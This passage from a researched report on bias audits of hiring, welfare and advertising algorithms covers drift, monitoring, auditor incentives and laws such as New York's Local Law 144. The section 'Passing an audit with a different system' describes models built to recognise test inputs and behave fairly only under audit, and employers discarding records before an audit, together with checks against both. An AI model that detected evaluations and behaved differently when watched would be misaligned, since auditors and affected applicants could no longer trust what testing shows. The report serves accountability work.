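For its first realistic test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

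The developers then reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to past cases in which a person with a non-Western nationality had needed investigation, and more weight to cases in which such a person had not. They did the reverse for Western nationalities. The gap in the city's chosen measure almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

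Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had widened other gaps, including one the city had not examined, between full-time parents and everyone else. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the theorems when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse, or from April to July according to the register. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the original bias.

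Lighthouse thinks the cut-off was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal. Chance may have contributed to the reversal. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, it would be 2.1. The measure of errors may also have been biased, because city staff decided which flags were wrong. If they were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, fewer flags against those applicants would have counted as errors.

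In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot whose algorithm contained "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not be sure the model was not discriminating, but he wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. His request was statistically reasonable. Assuming rates of 10% and 12.2%, the city would need about 6,400 applications, or a year at the pilot's pace, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between women and men.

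Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought more testing would not help. For example, reweighting by nationality could leave a bias against migrant women, and correcting that could leave a bias against migrant women in certain postcodes. He also objected to using past behaviour to judge what citizens will do. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, asked what else the city could have done with the money. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

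Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping it meant going back to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. Berkers's objection is hard to answer on grounds of fairness alone, but the model had also failed to reduce investigations, which was its main purpose.

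### Human review as a safeguard

Organisations often defend a model by saying that a person makes the final decision. Amsterdam planned three stages of human review and trained its staff not to trust the model too much. Whether review helps depends first on what reviewers see. For example, a recruiter who sees only the applications a model forwards can't reverse its mistaken rejections.

Even reviewers who see every application may repeat the model's bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs. Each participant had four minutes to pick three of five men for an interview. Two qualified candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants could not split three places evenly between the two qualified groups, so they had to favour one.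 The table shows how often they favoured the white candidates for well-paid jobs when given simulated AI advice of varying bias.

| AI advice | Advice that favoured white candidates | Choices that favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
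| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

People who rated the advice as poor still followed it to some extent. When participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing, their preference for Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs rose by about 13%, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

The experiment probably overstates how closely professional recruiters follow advice. The participants were members of the public working quickly, and in 15% of the original trials someone chose the unqualified candidate. The other four candidates were equally good, so following the advice didn't mean accepting a weaker one. The most important lesson doesn't depend on these details, though. This kind of bias is visible only across many decisions, and a reviewer usually looks at one file at a time. Each choice in the experiment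 looked reasonable by itself, and a participant who saw only a few recommendations could hardly have noticed a pattern.

Reviewers may also respond to the same advice differently depending on whom it concerns. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) reports that in an online experiment by Green and Chen, people who were given a risk score were more likely to predict a higher risk of reoffending for Black defendants. The evidence is mixed, since Dressel and Farid found that race did not affect people's predictions.

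A field experiment with a judge suggests smaller effects. In preliminary data from *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), providing Public Safety Assessment scores had little overall influence on the judge's decisions and did not substantially change racial differences in them. But the scores seemed to make the judge more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter towards men with high scores, which widened an existing gap between the sexes. Testing the scores alone would not have revealed this effect on the judge's decisions.

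A few uneven overrides can undo a model's good result. Suppose the employer in the running example adopts the less discriminatory model, which recommends 336 of 1,200 applicants from group A and 192 of 800 from group B. The ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.86. Recruiters then add 48 people from A and 16 from B whom the model rejected, and reject 24 from each group whom it recommended. The final selection rates are 30% for A and 23% for B, which lowers the ratio to 0.77. The recruiters followed the model in 94% of cases, but their overrides cause the system to fail a test that the model passes on its own.

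The auditor should therefore compare overrides in each direction by group, among people with similar scores. Knowing what reviewers would have decided without advice also helps. In one part of the experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants predicted each defendant's risk, then saw the algorithm's prediction and could change their answer. An employer could do the same with a random sample of applications and measure how much the advice changes its recruiters' judgments for each group.

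### Purchased models that change

An organisation that buys access to a language model doesn't control when the model changes. To find out how long an audit of such a model stays valid, Facchini tested models from five providers in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with a total of 248,400 calls. The models decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The founders differed only in university and in name, which signalled sex and origin.

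Every model favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 rounds of testing on the original business idea. With five more ideas, the effect remained statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and idea. The models also favoured women in all 16 rounds. These biases kept the same direction over time, but their size changed. For GPT-4.1, which OpenAI still offered under the same name a year later, the advantage of an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations.

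The changes in GPT-4.1 were significant when Facchini tested all nine measured effects together, but no single change passed the strictest test, so the evidence for drift in that model is moderate. Claude Fable 5.1 changed more clearly, from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks. One repetition per model is too few to distinguish a lasting change from ordinary variation between runs.

A replacement model can also move a bias to another part of the decision. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities more often than other founders by 7 percentage points, and its successor by 33 points. Among founders who received money, however, the gap in the amount shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who monitored only the amounts would have reported a large improvement.

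Two of the four models in the first round were retired within a year, a third was no longer available through the same service, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, is due to be shut down in January 2027. The notice periods in providers' policies range from zero to six months.

| Provider | Stated notice for ordinary models | What the provider did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Gave three months for GPT-4.1 |
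| Mistral | Six months | Gave three months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Still offers Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Google | None for stable versions | Redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8 |
| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek | Two to three weeks | Withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service tested |

None of the contracts guarantees a stable model, and no stated period is as long as the year for which some laws accept an audit. Facchini suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a class, since a bias may keep the same direction from one model to the next. This would help a regulator decide what to look for, but an employer still needs to know the size of the effect in the model it uses. The evidence that bias persists also comes from a single task and mainly concerns education, which is not a protected characteristic. An organisation that runs an open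 model on its own computers avoids the problem, because it decides when to change versions.

### A monitoring plan

Monitoring depends on records that the organisation starts to keep on the first day. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce its original division between training and test data. For each application, the log should contain:

- the date, the job, the inputs as the model received them, the score, the cut-off in force and the recommendation;
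- the model version requested, the version that the provider's response names, the exact prompt and the settings;
- the reviewer, the final decision and the reason for any override;
- the stage at which the person left the process, and any later outcome, such as job performance;
- a code that links to group membership, in a separate file that reviewers can't open.

The organisation then needs two kinds of test. In the first, it submits the same few hundred applications every week, including matched pairs, and compares the scores with earlier ones, allowing for the usual variation between runs. In the second, it compares the groups' selection rates among real applicants, at each stage and for the whole process. If the scores in the first test change, the model or its settings have probably changed. If only the selection rates change, a change in the applicants or the recruiters is the more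 likely cause.

Real outcomes are worth testing whenever enough have accumulated, perhaps every 2,000 applicants, rather than on a monthly schedule. An employer with 200 applicants a year will rarely detect drift this way, so it has to rely on the fixed applications and reading individual files.

Testing every month produces false alarms, just as testing many groups does. If each month's test uses only new applicants and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. If each month's test instead uses all the data since launch, the chance is still about 20%. Raising the threshold to 2.9 standard errors lowers the yearly risk for separate monthly tests to about 5%, but a lasting increase in the gap of one standard error would take almost three years to detect on average.

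A cumulative sum chart, a method from factory quality control, works better because it adds up small changes in the same direction. Let z be the amount by which this month's gap exceeds the gap at launch, in standard errors. The running total is

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + z − 0.5),

and the organisation investigates when the total exceeds 4. Suppose it accepted a gap of 4 percentage points at launch and has 2,000 applicants a month, so that one standard error is about 2 points.

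| Month | Gap between groups | z | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 points | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7 points | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5 points | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7 points | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 7 points | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 8 points | 2.0 | 5.0 |

No single month is unusual, but the sixth triggers an investigation. If nothing had changed, this rule would cause a false alarm about once in 28 years. On average, it detects a lasting increase of one standard error in about eight months and an increase of three standard errors in about two months. These figures assume that the organisation knows the gap at launch accurately, so it should estimate that gap from several rounds of applicants. Each additional group or job needs its own chart, which adds more false alarms.

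The chart detects only change, so a system that starts with an impact ratio of 0.70 and stays there will never trigger it. The organisation therefore also needs a limit on the disparity itself.

Some events call for a new test even if no alarm has been raised. Facchini recommends auditing again after a provider's retirement notice or redirect, and the same reasoning applies to changes inside the organisation.

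| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The provider announces a new version or redirect, or the response names a different model | Fixed applications, matched pairs, and the link between scores and performance |
| Someone edits the prompt or moves the cut-off | Selection rates on recent applications, before the change takes effect |
| The organisation recruits from a new source or for a new job | Selection rates and predictive accuracy for those applicants |
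| Someone adds, removes or reorders a tool | One set of applicants, followed through the whole process |
| The developers retrain the model on recent decisions | The labels, the missing outcomes and the search for a less discriminatory model |
| Overrides become more common or more uneven | Overrides by group, among people with similar scores |

The plan should name one person who can suspend the system and who does not report to the team whose costs or targets depend on it. An alarm should trigger an investigation with a deadline. The named person should suspend the system if the investigation confirms a disparity above the agreed limit that nobody can justify, or if nobody can establish which model has been making the recommendations. The organisation should set these conditions before launch. Amsterdam's officials ended up asking whether they could definitely rule out discrimination, a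 standard no pilot could have met.

An organisation that suspends the system also needs something to replace it. Returning to the previous model may be impossible if the provider has retired it, and returning to human decisions may bring back a different disparity. Amsterdam knew how its caseworkers had performed because it had tested them before the pilot. Without such a test, an organisation can't tell whether switching off the model will leave applicants better or worse off.

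## Auditors, their access, and laws that require audits

An employer's own analysts can run nearly every test described so far, but a rejected applicant can run almost none. An audit's findings therefore depend a good deal on who conducts it, and anyone may call themselves an auditor. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audit algorithms or do closely related work, and warned that outsiders can hardly verify a company's claim to have had its product audited. Davis and colleagues found the word "auditor" in fewer than half of the 58 works they reviewed, usually with no indication of the auditor's position or qualifications.

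### What each kind of auditor can see

| Auditor | Usual access | Reasons to hide or overlook a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Code, data, logs and the people who built the system | A bad result may delay a launch or become evidence in court |
| Paid outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | The auditor wants repeat business and may accept a narrow scope |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Staff are few, politicians set priorities, and many problems never produce a complaint |
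| Litigant | Whatever a court orders the other side to hand over | Each side looks for evidence that helps it, and a settlement may keep the rest secret |
| Journalist or researcher working without consent | Outputs, public records and leaks | A striking result is easier to publish, and many systems are out of reach |

Internal teams have the most access to a system but publish the least about it. Workday's bias tests, for example, remained privileged because its lawyers had managed them. Litigants can obtain internal material, but slowly. Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and in November 2026 the company could still argue that his side's expert lacked the data to analyse age. Among regulators, bank supervisors inspect lenders routinely, while the EEOC mostly waits for complaints. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) classified audits by who performs them and found that only some lead to any accountability.

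How an organisation pays its auditor can matter as much as the auditor's access. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Algorithm auditors appear to face much the same incentives as the auditors whom the factories chose and paid.

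Practitioners disagree about what independence requires. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working under New York City's audit law. Some prepared clients for audits, some performed audits, some advised on fixing problems, and some certified that another firm had done an audit properly. Several did more than one of these jobs. Two pointed out that US law bars accountants from selling certain other services to companies whose books they audit. Another thought that working closely with clients led to better data and therefore a better audit. Both views may be right, in which case a client should hire one firm to prepare the data and another to test the system. The interviewees also reported that some employers had audited themselves, reasoning that another department counted as independent.

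### The pymetrics audit

pymetrics, a start-up, screened job applicants with twelve short psychological games. Typically, 50 to 100 of an employer's best staff in a role played the games, a model learned how their play differed from other people's, and applicants who played in a similar way scored highly. In 2020 the company paid a team at Northeastern University to check its claim that every model passed the four-fifths rule before use. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) describe this "cooperative audit" in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

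The team that audited pymetrics took more care over its independence than most paid auditors do. The company paid the university through a grant, before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors published the contract, which allowed them to report problems after giving the company 30 days to fix them, and they didn't tell pymetrics which tests they planned. Pymetrics gave them its source code, internal manuals, the worksheets from seven completed projects, and the data from one of those projects.

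The code calculated the impact ratio correctly for two sexes and five racial groups, and used demographic data only for testing. The auditors then posed as a malicious client and submitted distorted staff data, but they couldn't get a biased model past the checks. Game data were missing more often for some racial groups than others, but filling the gaps differently did not make the model fail at any cut-off up to the 80th percentile. The process was weakest where it depended on people, because nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading an untested model. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer. Wilson and colleagues thought this reasonable and concluded that the company had passed.

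The company passed a narrow test. The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule as the standard. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance. They tested models on past players, selected to give each group equal numbers, and left out the company's later checks on real applicants. They also left out combinations of race and sex, reasoning that the EEOC does not treat these as protected groups. That was a poor reason, since a federal appeals court had already allowed a claim of discrimination specifically against Black women in 1980.

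Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states they did not alter the methods or results. Its list of exclusions is unusually frank, and a reader of the whole paper is unlikely to be misled, but a client who hears only that the product "passed an independent audit" could easily believe someone had checked whether the games work.

### Auditing Facebook from outside

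An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Facebook's software decides who in that audience sees the advertisement. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, tested this second step without the company's help by buying job advertisements with identical target audiences and varying the text and picture. Facebook showed the advertisements for lumber jobs to an audience that was 72% white and 90% male, those for supermarket cashier jobs to one that was 85% female, and those for taxi jobs to one that was 75% Black.

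Facebook reported the sex and location of the people reached, but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from some areas and Black voters from others, so that they could infer race from location. They then swapped the areas to check that geography was not the cause.

To test whether users produced the skew by clicking on some pictures more than others, the researchers made the pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Delivery remained skewed, which suggests that Facebook's software classified the pictures and predicted who would respond.

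The company could still have answered that more men are qualified for lumber jobs. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann addressed this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by pairing ads for jobs that need similar qualifications at companies with different proportions of men and women. Domino's and Instacart both wanted delivery drivers, but about 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. Another pair of ads sought software engineers for Nvidia and Netflix. Facebook's delivery was skewed towards the sex already more common at each company, but the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn. The comparison makes qualifications an unlikely explanation for the result on Facebook. It doesn't rule out skew on LinkedIn for other jobs, because the researchers tested only a few.

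In 2022 the Justice Department settled a housing case against Facebook's owner, Meta, which paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to change how it delivers housing advertisements. Kim and Eisler (2026) note in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that the department called this its first case challenging algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

Researchers who work this way take some legal risk. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that creating fictitious profiles for an audit does not violate the main US anti-hacking law merely because it breaks a website's terms of service. A company can still close the researchers' accounts. Most hiring and lending systems are also harder to access than Facebook, where almost anyone can buy an advertisement.

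### What outputs alone can't show

An auditor who sees only outputs can establish that a disparity exists, and a matched-input test can show that a name or a career break affects the score. But the auditors of Facebook could not tell which part of the software caused the skew or how to remove it. Many of the legal questions also depend on facts that outputs don't reveal: what a model learned to predict, whose records it learned from, why the builders chose an input, and whether they rejected a less discriminatory model.

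Auditors are especially likely to miss rules that rarely apply. Suppose a model penalises membership of a Black professional association that appears on 1 in 5,000 CVs. An auditor who submits 1,000 randomly chosen CVs has an 18% chance of including any that mention it. An auditor with access to the model's inputs and weights might find the rule in an afternoon.

Companies object that full access would expose trade secrets. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends that lawmakers consider a compromise in which auditors can run any test on the model through an interface, without seeing or copying its parameters. This would probably meet most technical needs, but auditors should also ask for the minutes and messages that show why people made a choice, which the interface would not supply.

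### Passing an audit with a different system

Access doesn't help if the system an auditor examines behaves differently from the one in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. A company could similarly make a model discriminate less during an audit, provided the company can tell test cases from real ones.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes models built to mislead two popular tools for explaining a model's decisions. The tools submit many slightly altered records to a model, and these records tend to look unlike real people. One of the study's models detected the artificial records and used a harmless feature to classify them, but used only race to decide about real people. The tools often reported the harmless feature as the most important one.

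An employer can cheat much more simply by removing records before the audit. The employer with 2,000 applicants could discard 160 of the 632 rejected applications from group B as "incomplete" before handing over its data. The selection rate for B would rise from 21% to 26%, and the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.88, without any more interviews. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that New York's rules contain so little about sampling that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows with excellent results. An employer may also remove records honestly, for reasons that affect one group more, so the auditor should compare the number of records with an independent count of applications.

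The pymetrics auditors assumed that the company had shown them its real code. To confirm this, they watched a data scientist train and deploy a model. A stronger check is to draw past applications at random from the live log, run them through the audited model, and compare the new scores with those recorded at the time. If the company had used a different model for 5% of applications, and that model gave different scores, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch. With a language model, the auditor has to allow for variation in scores between runs. The check also assumes that the log is accurate, which the auditor can test by asking some applicants what decisions they received.

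### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

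If the tool selects candidates, the auditor must calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If it produces scores, the auditor instead calculates a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data and must state how many people's race or sex is unknown. The required calculations do not cover age or disability.

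The median is a poor substitute for the employer's cut-off. In the earlier example of bell-curve scores, the impact ratio was 0.89 at a low cut-off and 0.50 at a high one. With 1,200 applicants from A and 800 from B, the law's median-based calculation would give about 0.80 whichever cut-off the employer used.

The law sets no minimum ratio for passing an audit and does not require an employer to stop using a tool that falls below 0.80, though other discrimination laws still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules let the auditor decide how to gain access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

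Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if a tool replaces human discretion or "substantially assists" it, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a model's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25% is covered. If it raises the interview to 40% and lowers references to 20%, it is not covered, even though the same model's score still counts for 40%.

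Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to measure the law's effect. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had published an audit. Twenty-six employers answered a follow-up survey, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

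An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may have posted the report where nobody can find it, or may not use a tool that requires one. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Their sample also came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.80, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that figure. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Selective publication seems the most likely explanation for the difference.

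A larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues looks less favourable. Of its 116 audits, from 44 reports published up to November 2024, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.80. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. A full audit has 23 ratios, one for each of two sexes, seven racial categories and their 14 combinations. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.80, as the first study implies, about 40% of audits would contain at least one such ratio.

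Many of the audits could not have revealed much about the employer that posted them. Sixteen percent of the reports used invented test data, and at least one auditor had generated the scores with a random-number function. Reports that used real data often combined it from several employers, and rarely made clear how much came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies posted reports that seem to contain identical results for the same vendor's tools. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that the city's own worked example appears to merge data across jobs and employers.

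Missing demographic data is an even wider problem, affecting 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much it could matter. If s people were selected out of n known members of a group, and x more applicants are of unknown group, the true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

Suppose the employer in the running example has 200 further applicants whose group it doesn't know. B's selection rate could then be anywhere from 168/1,000 to 368/1,000, and its impact ratio from 0.56 to 1.23 if A's rate stays at 30%. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.80. This is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely all to come from one group. If the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, the share would be 28%.

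An auditor can narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the employer selected. If it selected 52 of the 200, the ratio must lie between 0.59 and 0.86. The law does not require auditors to report the number selected. The rules also forbid auditors to estimate race or sex, although some told Groves and colleagues that the practice continues. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is.

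DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The Comptroller criticised how the city handled complaints and reviewed compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 cases of potential non-compliance among the same companies. These cases may not all be violations, because a website doesn't show how much weight an employer gives a score.

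The city agency accepted most of the 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Neither step changes the definition that lets employers exclude themselves.

### What other laws require

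Colorado has moved away from requiring organisations to assess their own systems. Its 2024 act would have required them to manage the risks and assess the impact of AI used in important decisions, but on 14 May 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed the act before those duties began. Most of the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, organisations must tell people when they use automated technology in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. They must send another notice after an adverse decision and keep records for three years. The law applies if the output is more than a trivial factor in the decision, so an employer can't avoid it just by giving the output less weight than other factors, as it can in New York.

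The new Colorado law does not require bias audits, and only the attorney general can enforce it. But if someone wins a claim under discrimination law, the Colorado law divides liability between the developer and the user according to fault and bars them from shifting their shares to each other by contract. Goodwin expects this to encourage both to test their systems.

Under California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, whether an employer tested its tools for bias is relevant when someone brings a claim, as are the quality of the testing, its results and the employer's response to them. The regulations don't require testing, but employers must keep the related records for four years. Separate state privacy regulations require some businesses to assess risks before using automated technology for significant decisions. Kim and Eisler point out that a business sends the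 regulator only a summary and an executive's attestation, and does not routinely report figures by group.

New Jersey's rules of December 2025 set out how disparate-impact claims apply to automated tools but do not require an annual audit. The state had already warned that an organisation may be liable for a tool it bought. Illinois, besides banning discriminatory effects, requires employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

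The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed duties, but those relevant to discrimination do not yet apply. The Act classes most systems for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits as high-risk. Their providers will have to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They will also have to examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. In May 2026 the EU institutions agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

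Testing for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, which European privacy law restricts. The AI Act allows a provider to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must limit access, share the data with nobody else, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. Outside auditors will have to work within the ban on sharing, perhaps by running their tests on the provider's own computers.

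The EU's AI Act seldom requires an outside auditor. For hiring and credit systems, the provider assesses its own compliance. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, but most private employers need not. By contrast, the Digital Services Act requires independent audits every year for online platforms with more than 45 million users, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes.

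### The arguments over mandatory audits

The main argument for compulsory audits is that the people a system rejects can't see the evidence they need. Kim and Eisler, who make this argument more strongly than most, also contend that disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than it suits people, contrary to the common view that civil rights law can't cope with algorithms. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, which makes its results easier to analyse. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they value being able to rerun it, because a court can then test the employer's justification and the claimant's proposed alternative. An algorithm is also a single, identifiable practice, whereas in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) the Supreme Court could find no common practice in the separate judgments of thousands of managers.

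One reform proposal is based on the view that few claims succeed because applicants don't know that an algorithm judged them and have no figures on how other applicants fared. Under the proposal, courts would let testers sue over synthetic applications, as they have let housing testers sue since 1982. Employers, lenders and landlords would report outcomes by group, and regulators could demand aggregate results without seeing code.

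Kim and Eisler are probably right that information is the first obstacle, but they seem too confident about the rest. Language models vary between runs, vendors replace them, and recruiters override them, while the Justice Department is trying to narrow the law. Kim and Eisler concede that correcting a disparity may require attention to race that the Supreme Court increasingly forbids. Their reporting duty is based on the EEOC's annual workforce survey, which the agency has since voted to end.

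Opponents of mandates worry that audits can give false assurance. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that claimed its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening, but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another finding was that one auditor passed systems that had no demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

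A mandate can also leave employers worse off for publishing their audit results. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has given claimants evidence against it, and New York offers no protection in return. Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer that publishes nothing could in theory be fined up to $547,500 a year, but the city has seldom checked for violations. A lawyer could therefore reasonably advise against publishing. Each employer must also pay for annual audits, even when hundreds of them use the same tool and only the vendor can supply the data. Auditors described vendors as one of their biggest obstacles.

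Supporters reply that even a weak law changes habits. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had, for the first time, described their systems in one document and discussed bias across departments. One auditor called the law a "first pancake", usually awful but necessary for the ones that follow. No one has shown that the law reduced discrimination, and too few audits have been published to show whether it did.

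Colorado in effect relies on the threat of liability to make organisations test without being ordered to. Evidence from lending counts against this approach, because firms there worry more about examiners than about lawsuits. Requiring audits seems worthwhile if a regulator receives complete outcome data, can check the auditor's work, and can demand an explanation for bad results. New York's law meets none of these conditions, so its failure is weak evidence against a law that meets them.

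### A checklist for judging an audit report

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, recommends judging a system against criteria fixed in advance, as financial auditors do with accounts. A reader can judge the audit report the same way. If the report doesn't answer one of these questions, that doesn't necessarily mean anything was concealed, but the reader should not assume a favourable answer.

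1. Which system did the auditor test? Look for the version, the settings, the cut-off and the dates, and for a check that past decisions came from the same system.
2. Who chose and paid the auditor, what else does the auditor sell to the client, and could the client block publication?
3. What standard did the auditor apply, and what result would have counted as failure?
4. What did the auditor agree not to examine? If the report has no such list, compare its contents with the stages of the decision.
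5. Did the auditor see code, training data and internal messages, or only outputs?
6. Whose data are in the results? An employer's own applicants are better evidence than pooled data, and invented data can't show how the system affects real applicants.
7. Who removed records, for what reasons, and how many from each group?
8. How many people are of unknown race or sex, and what happened to them?
9. Does the report give the number of applicants and selections in each group, with margins of error, for each job and at the cut-off in use?
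10. Does it cover age, disability and combinations of characteristics, or explain why not?
11. Did anyone test whether the score predicts good work, and search for a less discriminatory model?
12. Does the audit follow applicants to the final decision, including human overrides?
13. What did the organisation change afterwards, who is responsible, and what will trigger the next audit?
14. Could another auditor repeat the calculations from the material that the organisation has kept?
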